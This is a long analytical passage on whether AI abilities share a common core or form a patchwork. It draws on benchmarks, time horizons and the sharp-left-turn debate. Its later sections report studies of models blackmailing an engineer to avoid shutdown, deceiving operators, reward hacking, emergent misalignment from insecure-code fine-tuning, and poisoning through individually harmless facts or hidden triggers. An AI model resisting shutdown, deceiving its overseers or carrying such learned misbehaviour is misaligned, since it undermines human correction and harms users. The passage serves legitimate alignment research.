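If performance on hard tasks depends mostly on a common core, weak areas should catch up more or less together as systems improve, including areas the systems weren't trained on. On the patchwork view, gaps should close first where developers have plenty of data or a computer can check the answers, and last where neither is true.

The predictions are less distinct than they look, because a task usually requires more than reasoning. Suppose a model reads text perfectly but misreads half of all diagrams, and reasons correctly 80 per cent of the time. It will score 80 per cent on problems in text and 40 per cent on the same problems in diagrams. If its reasoning improves to 98 per cent, the scores rise to 98 and 49 per cent, and the gap grows from 40 points to 49, even though the model uses the same reasoning for both kinds of problem. A poor memory or a missing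 tool could have the same effect.

A lasting gap therefore counts against a common core only if no such bottleneck explains it. Researchers can check for a bottleneck by giving a model the same problem in a form that avoids the suspected weakness.

### Words and pictures

Haznitrama and colleagues made this comparison with the clinical tests they adapted for ten models. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The models could see all their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them. When GPT-5 saw the boxes only as a picture, it scored 0.631 out of 1. Adding a text description raised the score to 0.989, although the text contained no new information. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble doing it from a picture alone.

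The format made no significant difference to 11 human volunteers on this test. On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. The researchers note that the stronger models' mistakes with pictures came mostly from losing track of the boxes, not from misreading the picture. But if a model loses track mainly when it has to rely on pictures, weak vision is still the most likely cause, so the gap between text and pictures is compatible with a common core.

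Older results show a similar gap and another that has since disappeared. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which 18 language models took an intelligence test first published in 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 per cent of the numerical ones, and no model scored above 20 per cent at finding the missing number in a pattern.

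GPT-4 is several generations old, and its successors' performance in mathematics suggests that they no longer share its weakness with numbers, but Haznitrama and colleagues still found the weakness with pictures in models from late 2025. The patchwork view can explain why numerical ability improved first, because developers can easily generate and check numerical problems. But computers can also check answers to visual puzzles, so automatic grading can't be the whole explanation.

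### What the results in mathematics show

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of research-style problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. It is a general-purpose model that OpenAI also sells for programming, computer use and office work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that another general-purpose model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had the top score on the revised FrontierMath in June. But some of the year's most famous proofs came from unreleased models, which may have had extra training in mathematics.

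A model cannot recall the proof of an open conjecture from its training data, because the proof isn't there. These results therefore rule out pure memorisation, but not a patchwork of skills that combine in new ways. The patchwork view also predicts the fastest progress in mathematics, because developers can check answers and repeatedly reward correct ones. A general-purpose model may have had separate training of this kind in each field it is good at.

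Excellence in mathematics would be more informative if it reliably brought excellence elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, apparently had the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering.

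Programming has plenty of training data, and much of the work can be graded automatically, so the patchwork view's usual reasons for a gap don't apply. The gap is only a few points and probably comes from what each company worked on, as with the "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's benchmark data.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which may be the score that fits the patchwork view least well. The benchmark is meant to test the ability to learn, using unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. But developers can build similar games for a model to practise on and score its attempts automatically. The score would be stronger evidence of a common core if the model had reached it without such practice.

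### Work without an answer key

Tasks that no computer can grade are a better test, especially if they involve only text. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on these open-ended tasks and on tasks with checkable answers. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

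METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that require judgement to METR's usual tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Poor vision can't explain the second result, and missing tools probably can't either. It is the clearest sign here of a gap in thinking itself, though philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good.

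Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders held the models to the same standards as employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

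*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, so the index misses something that the work requires. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the comparison by Kan and colleagues, which also used professional tasks, so the missing factor isn't simply an ability to do "real work". Epoch AI's study had so few tasks that large differences on two or three of them could account for much of the gap.

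Models in the November study also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could make the gap hard to close, because developers often use models as graders when no automatic check exists. If the grader can't recognise better work, training will not reward it.

### How much of the gap comes from checking?

Part of the difference between mathematics and office work may come from how people score them. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently 82 per cent of the time. It will meet all 20 only

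0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent of the time. If the model improves to 98 per cent on each requirement, it will produce a fully acceptable report 67 per cent of the time. An all-or-nothing standard can therefore hide steady improvement for a long time and then show a sudden jump.

A single error can ruin a proof or a report. But if a computer can check proofs, a model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt can make 200 independent attempts and have a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one right. Finding a good report this way would require someone to read all 200. A model equally skilled at both tasks would therefore seem excellent at mathematics and poor at office work.

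This can't explain the whole difference in results, since the models also scored lower on the individual requirements of open-ended tasks. But it does mean we can't infer the size of the difference in skill from the difference in results.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares models' abilities across fields using METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. On software and research tasks, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

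The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to distinguish between models at that level.

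The differences between fields are much larger than this uncertainty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also reports that horizons in other fields have grown exponentially, much as in software, but from different levels. An early comparison in 2025 put the horizon for operating a desktop computer at about a hundredth of those for software, mathematics contests and scientific questions.

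If the time horizons in two fields grow at the same exponential rate, a hundredfold difference between them is a fixed delay. A horizon has to double about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to grow a hundredfold, which takes a little over two years if it doubles every four months and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. The ratio between the fields stays the same, while the difference in hours keeps growing. So people can look at the same trends and conclude that the gap is stable, that it is widening, or that the weaker field is only a few years behind.

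Parallel trends, like correlated scores, could happen because a common core is improving, with separate obstacles in each field, or because developers are working on every field at once.

Models can reason well in a field and still have a short horizon there. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are indirect and the tasks differ. One reason to expect such a difference, according to METR, is that its horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do than to the work of someone who knows the job. Missing background knowledge, like poor eyesight, would limit even a brilliant new employee.

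### Uneven compared with whom?

All these measures use people as the standard. A person takes a second to find a button on a screen and days to write a complicated program, so a model that succeeds equally often at both will have a short horizon for finding buttons and a long one for programming.

Scores have the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on two tests. People average 95 per cent on the first, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 50 per cent on the second, with a standard deviation of 20. The model is 2.5 standard deviations below the human average on the first test and 2 above it on the second. Its profile looks very jagged relative to people, even though its accuracy is the same on both tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would have this effect because it proposes ranking systems against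 a sample of adults on ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. Ranking systems this way is sensible for predicting which human tasks they can take over, but less so for finding out how they are organised.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that the human mix of abilities has no special standing. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Human abilities are uneven too, since people learn languages easily but have tiny working memories and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a different pattern of strengths and surprising errors. On this view, a system could make silly mistakes and still have general intelligence, or get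 a high IQ score without having it.

They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argue that any single scale for it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much weight to give each goal and environment. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly describe humans as specialists in what mattered for survival. Ordinary computer programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, so he is superb only compared with other people. Engineers found chess much easier to automate than walking, even though walking seems simpler to us.

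These arguments remove one objection to a common core, because a system could have such a core and still look strange to us, but they aren't evidence that a common core exists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity. However, their argument about weights concerns how to measure ability, and a shared mechanism could exist even if nobody could agree on a scale.

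Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on what people find easy, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ from each other on tasks where the index predicts a tie. As models improve, what is difficult for them may also become more similar to what is difficult for people. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether the same versions of their tests were difficult for each model as for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as people matched one another, while the other eight models showed no relation to it or a negative one. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

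### Are the gaps narrowing?

Several weak areas improved quickly in 2026, as these results show.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects completed to a client's standard | 2.5% | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 2025 to July 2026 |
| The strategy video game Slay the Spire | Best models struggled to win | Over 90% of games won at the basic level | Six months to October 2026 |
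| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Between two OpenAI models |
| Best average on Epoch AI's work tasks | 65% | 82% | October to November 2026 |

The freelance figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Fable 5 led the revised FrontierMath and set the record for freelance work, but still failed 84 per cent of the freelance projects. Its success rate was about six times the original one, though the rise doesn't come only from better networks, because the newer models also had better supporting software. The gap between freelance work and a field where models score close to 100 per cent may still have grown, so the rise is compatible with the growing chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. The measured gap may now start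 to shrink, because mathematics scores that are already near the maximum can't rise much further.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says that the remaining gaps are also harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

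Over the past year, systems have improved at most of the things they were bad at, but at different times and speeds. Their weakness with numbers disappeared well before their weakness with pictures, and their judgement still lags behind their programming and mathematics. This pattern is closer to what the patchwork view predicts than to the gaps closing together. Computers cannot grade most freelance work, so a strict version of the patchwork view would predict slower progress there than systems have made, although developers may have paid people to supply examples and grades.

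Epoch AI's work tasks are useful here because few developers are likely to have trained models specifically for them. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in under a month, which suggests that improvements made for other purposes carried over to these tasks. OpenAI's best score stayed at 65 per cent.

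## How strong a version do the arguments built on it need?

A forecaster can use scores that rise together without knowing why they do, but someone who argues that nobody can build a useful AI scientist without also building a dangerous one has to know what the two abilities have in common. The table lists five conclusions people draw from clustering, with the weakest version of the claim that would support each. The fifth, the "sharp left turn", combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Alignment here means that a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.

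| Conclusion | Weakest version that would support it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One index can track and forecast AI progress | Score correlation | The correlation lasts, and the tests resemble the tasks people care about |
| 2. Systems will be capable in areas nobody trained them for | Transfer | The transfer reaches areas that pretraining barely covered |
| 3. Developers can't have useful scientific ability without dangerous ability | Common core | Developers can't withhold the other things that the dangerous ability requires |
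| 4. High ability brings goal-directed behaviour with it | Common core | The core consists of planning, and the system plans for goals nobody gave it |
| 5a. Abilities will generalise far | Transfer | It works in situations very unlike the training |
| 5b. They will do so in many fields at once | Shared mechanism | The same weak part holds all those fields back |
| 5c. They will do so suddenly | None | Something important arrives abruptly |
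| 5d. They will generalise further than alignment | None | Values don't depend on the structure that abilities share |

### One index for progress

An index needs only correlated scores to summarise today's systems, but a forecast also assumes that the correlation will last. If laboratories specialise more, as Krakauer suspects they have begun to, systems with the same index score will be quite different. This is already true of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but did very differently on its work tasks. Forecasting when AI will run a laboratory therefore also requires knowing how closely performance at that job tracks the index.

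An index of ability can't also serve as an index of safety. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests, covering deception, factual accuracy and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked). The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, whereas Epoch AI's median for ability benchmarks was 0.73. The first principal component explained 28 per cent of the variance in the alignment scores, compared with 15 to 21 per cent in shuffled data. The comparison with Epoch AI's figure is rough because the models and tests differ, but good conduct on one test seems to predict conduct on another much less well than performance on one ability benchmark predicts performance on another.

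### Abilities nobody trained

"Nobody trained it" can mean that nobody intended the system to have an ability, or that nothing in the training data prepared the system for it. Unintended abilities don't require clustering, because a pure patchwork of separate skills could learn lock-picking and forgery independently from internet text. So even someone who rejects every version of the claim has good reason to test new models for abilities their developers didn't intend.

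For a system to have abilities it was never prepared for, what it learns in some fields must carry over to very different ones, which is called far transfer. Soares expects a system to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to do so. The transfer experiments support this only modestly, since the clearest gains came in subjects that pretraining had already covered well.

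Transfer also can't supply missing facts. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes reads Pope as treating new experimental data as the main limit on how far an AI could get ahead of human science. Byrnes thinks theory matters more, because some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and published papers already contain much useful data that nobody has analysed properly. If he is right, a system that reasons well could make a lot of progress in a new field using existing evidence. But it would need good judgement about which ideas make sense, and current models still seem weak at tasks that need it.

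### Correlated but separable

The third conclusion says that two abilities are inseparable, and a high correlation can't establish this. Suppose we score many systems on science and on some dangerous ability, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and they correlate at 0.8. A system at exactly the 99th percentile in science is 2.33 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on the dangerous ability is 0.8 × 2.33, or 1.86 standard deviations above average, and actual scores vary around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The chance that it scores less than one standard deviation above average is

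Φ((1 − 1.86) / 0.6) ≈ 0.076

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. So about one such system in 13 would be superb at science and unremarkable at the dangerous ability. Averaged over the whole top 1 per cent in science, which includes even better systems, the chance is 3.8 per cent. A developer who trained 20 systems from that group independently would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one with this profile.

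That calculation assumes nobody is trying to separate the two abilities. Height and weight correlate in people, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. Developers could widen the gap by training for science and against the dangerous ability, or by withholding dangerous facts, as the filtering experiments did with biological weapons. The example doesn't show that such a system would be safe, because "one standard deviation above average" only compares it with other systems. If they all improve, even an average system may eventually be dangerous.

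To conclude that developers *can't* separate scientific ability from the ability to do harm, one must show that whatever makes a system good at science is nearly everything it needs to do harm. That requires a common core, or at least an equally thorough overlap between the two abilities. The conclusion also depends on how much science people want. In their dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed systems trained only on fields like mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that one with the general ability of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, and was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

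He was also thinking of a very demanding use, in which AI would do something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. His stand-in example was self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's AI chips. Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research instead. Yudkowsky considered this even more dangerous, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He may be right about both projects, but that would not mean his argument applies to a system that only designs better batteries.

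### Does ability bring goals with it?

Yudkowsky's case for the fourth conclusion starts from the idea that solving a hard problem is a search, in which the system considers possible actions, predicts their results and keeps the ones that score well. The same search process could serve any goal, including one its developers didn't intend. A long project also seems to need something that keeps choosing steps toward the goal as results come in. If a cure for a disease takes 12 experiments and each has ten possible results, a complete plan written in advance would have a trillion branches. Whatever the goal, getting money or avoiding being switched off will often help.

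Chess programs are a counterexample to the simplest form of this argument. They search and evaluate, but they never try to acquire money, because their search covers only moves on a board. Anyone making the argument therefore has to say how difficult a task must be, and how closely it must involve the outside world, before a system that can do it becomes dangerous. Ngo thought that a system trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world better than people do and still lack much of the machinery for pursuing goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whether or not its makers call the task intellectual. This is true, but it doesn't show that the system chooses its outputs for those effects.

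The conclusion requires a common core that consists of planning. If the core were only a way of forming accurate beliefs, the system Ngo described would remain possible. Being able to plan is also different from having goals of one's own. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the alignment researcher Owain Evans guessed that most sophisticated goal-pursuit in current models works through the character the model is playing rather than through a hidden agent with alien aims, though he allowed that reward hacking might be an exception.

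Commercial AI systems may become goal-directed even if ability alone doesn't produce goals, because companies sell agents and reward them in training for finishing long tasks. So the existence of capable agents isn't evidence that ability produces goals. Testing that would require training a system to a very high level of ability on prediction alone and seeing whether it began to pursue goals.

### The sharp left turn

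Soares illustrates the fifth conclusion with an imaginary company whose AI learns to act in many games and simulated worlds. The company trains it to let certain characters remove it from a game and to give good answers to moral questions, and the training seems to work. Then the system starts to master subjects far outside its training. Its accurate ways of thinking carry over to these subjects, but its willingness to be switched off does not, and it begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

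Abilities could generalise this far if the system began to learn in some way other than gradient descent, much as human culture overtook genetic evolution. For example, it might keep notes for itself, or training might produce a general way of learning that replaced its narrower methods.

Many abilities could improve at once even without a common core. Suppose each of 100 professional jobs requires four skills of its own, which a model gets right 95 per cent of the time, and also a long-term memory, which works only 5 per cent of the time. The model then completes each job about 4 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.05). If its memory improves to 90 per cent, the figure rises to about 73 per cent. All 100 jobs improve together, although 400 of the 401 abilities are used in only one job. The change is as sudden as the improvement in memory, and a developer might add a better memory in a single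 release. So a patchwork network could also take something like a sharp left turn.

Byrnes places the turn at the point where AI can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without human help. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, possibly a couple of years. The danger also depends on people either not noticing the change or being unable to fix the system in time.

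The claim that alignment will lag behind has a different basis. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but humans invented contraception once they understood reproduction. Yudkowsky's explanation is that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training situation and the wrong behaviour elsewhere. This is why Soares thinks his attractor well does not determine a system's goals.

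So far, more capable models also seem to be more aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes this on several measures, though it says the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes. Soares predicted such improvements and said they wouldn't reassure him, because he expects the failure to come only after the sharp turn. His position is consistent, but it makes the claim very hard to test before the turn happens. He did say that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn.

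### Emergent misalignment

If the structure that abilities share also carried values, training that extended a system's skills to new fields might also extend its good conduct. Much of the evidence on how conduct spreads comes from emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

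Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases where it appeared, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task before its conduct got worse, so stopping training early avoided the problem.

A network trained on bad code could learn only to write bad code, so it is surprising that its other behaviour changes too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn this narrow solution if training also penalises departures from its original answers, but that the broad solution fits the training data better and withstands disturbance better. Evans suggests that training finds a generally bad character more easily because an assistant who is malicious only about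 Python, and kind about everything else, is very odd and hardly ever appears in pretraining text.

Two studies found internal structure that fits this explanation. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each head pushed the model towards misaligned answers. The same three heads were in the top five in all three copies, which would happen by chance far less than one time in a thousand. Restoring the original activity of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial model, 42 to 11 in the sports model and 39 to 23 in the medical model. However, the test used only nine questions, and all three copies started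 from the same weights.

Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences overlapped heavily across four subjects. Removing this activity throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it didn't separate broad misalignment from that behaviour.

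*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that one general direction of activity explains the effect. It measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the original model's representations. The further the question, the less harmful the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. The directions for bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misalignment was uneven and that activity recorded before the harmful training could predict it.

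Li and colleagues compared models after training, while Nadaf examined a different model before training, so both could be right. A network may have one representation of a reckless speaker that some kinds of training use more than others. Either way, these experiments show shared mechanisms for conduct. None of them tested whether the models had become better at anything, so they don't show that models acquire values along with skills.

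### A worry and a hope

On the worrying interpretation, a small mistake in training can spoil a system's behaviour in places nobody thinks to check. Evans described a model that his team trained on 90 individually harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. A filter that checked each example separately would have found nothing wrong.

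If good conduct spreads as bad conduct does, the same mechanism is a reason for hope. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded good conduct in them. The model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. A version trained on many subjects did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

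What developers teach seems to matter a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from engaging in misconduct such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the test. It also improved conduct on a broader assessment.

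OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The models differed on questions close to the documents, but mostly not in ordinary conversations or tests of agents. On one test, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. The experiment left out ordinary safety training, and the documents might have a different effect when combined with it.

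*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they learned from beforehand. This supports Soares's point that examples of good behaviour leave a system's values undetermined, but it also suggests that developers can influence which values the system adopts.

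Evans would expect the effects of narrow ethical training to spread too, but he doesn't think this is equivalent in practice to the spread of misalignment. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a very particular kind of good conduct, with extreme reliability. If a billion people use a model and one in a thousand encounters serious misconduct, a million people are affected.

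### Accepting one claim without the other

Some people accept that abilities generalise widely and still expect AI to go well. Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, because knowing what you want is easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that has learned such preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace also dispute the lesson from evolution, since most people still want children and the species has not died out.

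*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* grants that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but points out that this doesn't settle how hard alignment is, because what matters is whether a system is aligned well enough before its abilities take off. A reader adds in reply that a system with good enough aims would use its growing abilities to find and repair its own faults. The essay's author still leans towards thinking alignment is extremely hard, but admits to having no strong argument for this.

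Byrnes thinks the optimists are mostly right about AI that works with people at every step. He doubts that the same values would survive in a system that keeps learning on its own, because new knowledge changes its options and how it understands its aims. People take drugs to suppress a hunger drive that served their ancestors well, and an AI might similarly revise motives its developers had carefully trained. This concern is reasonable, but it comes more from the system's autonomy than from clustering, and developers have some control over how much autonomy they allow.

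There are reasons to worry even if capabilities don't cluster. Developers can train a dangerous skill directly, and a system with a patchwork of skills can be able to hack but lack good judgement. A system can also do damage without coherent goals. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* raises the possibility that advanced AI will fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal.

If good conduct is a patchwork too, developers have to teach it separately for each kind of situation, and may miss some. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that something like this had happened with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of conversations and didn't prepare it for ethical dilemmas it faced as an agent. Evans's team produced a stranger gap by training a model on recipes that were poisonous if they contained seafood and normal otherwise. When asked how to make money quickly, the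 model suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.
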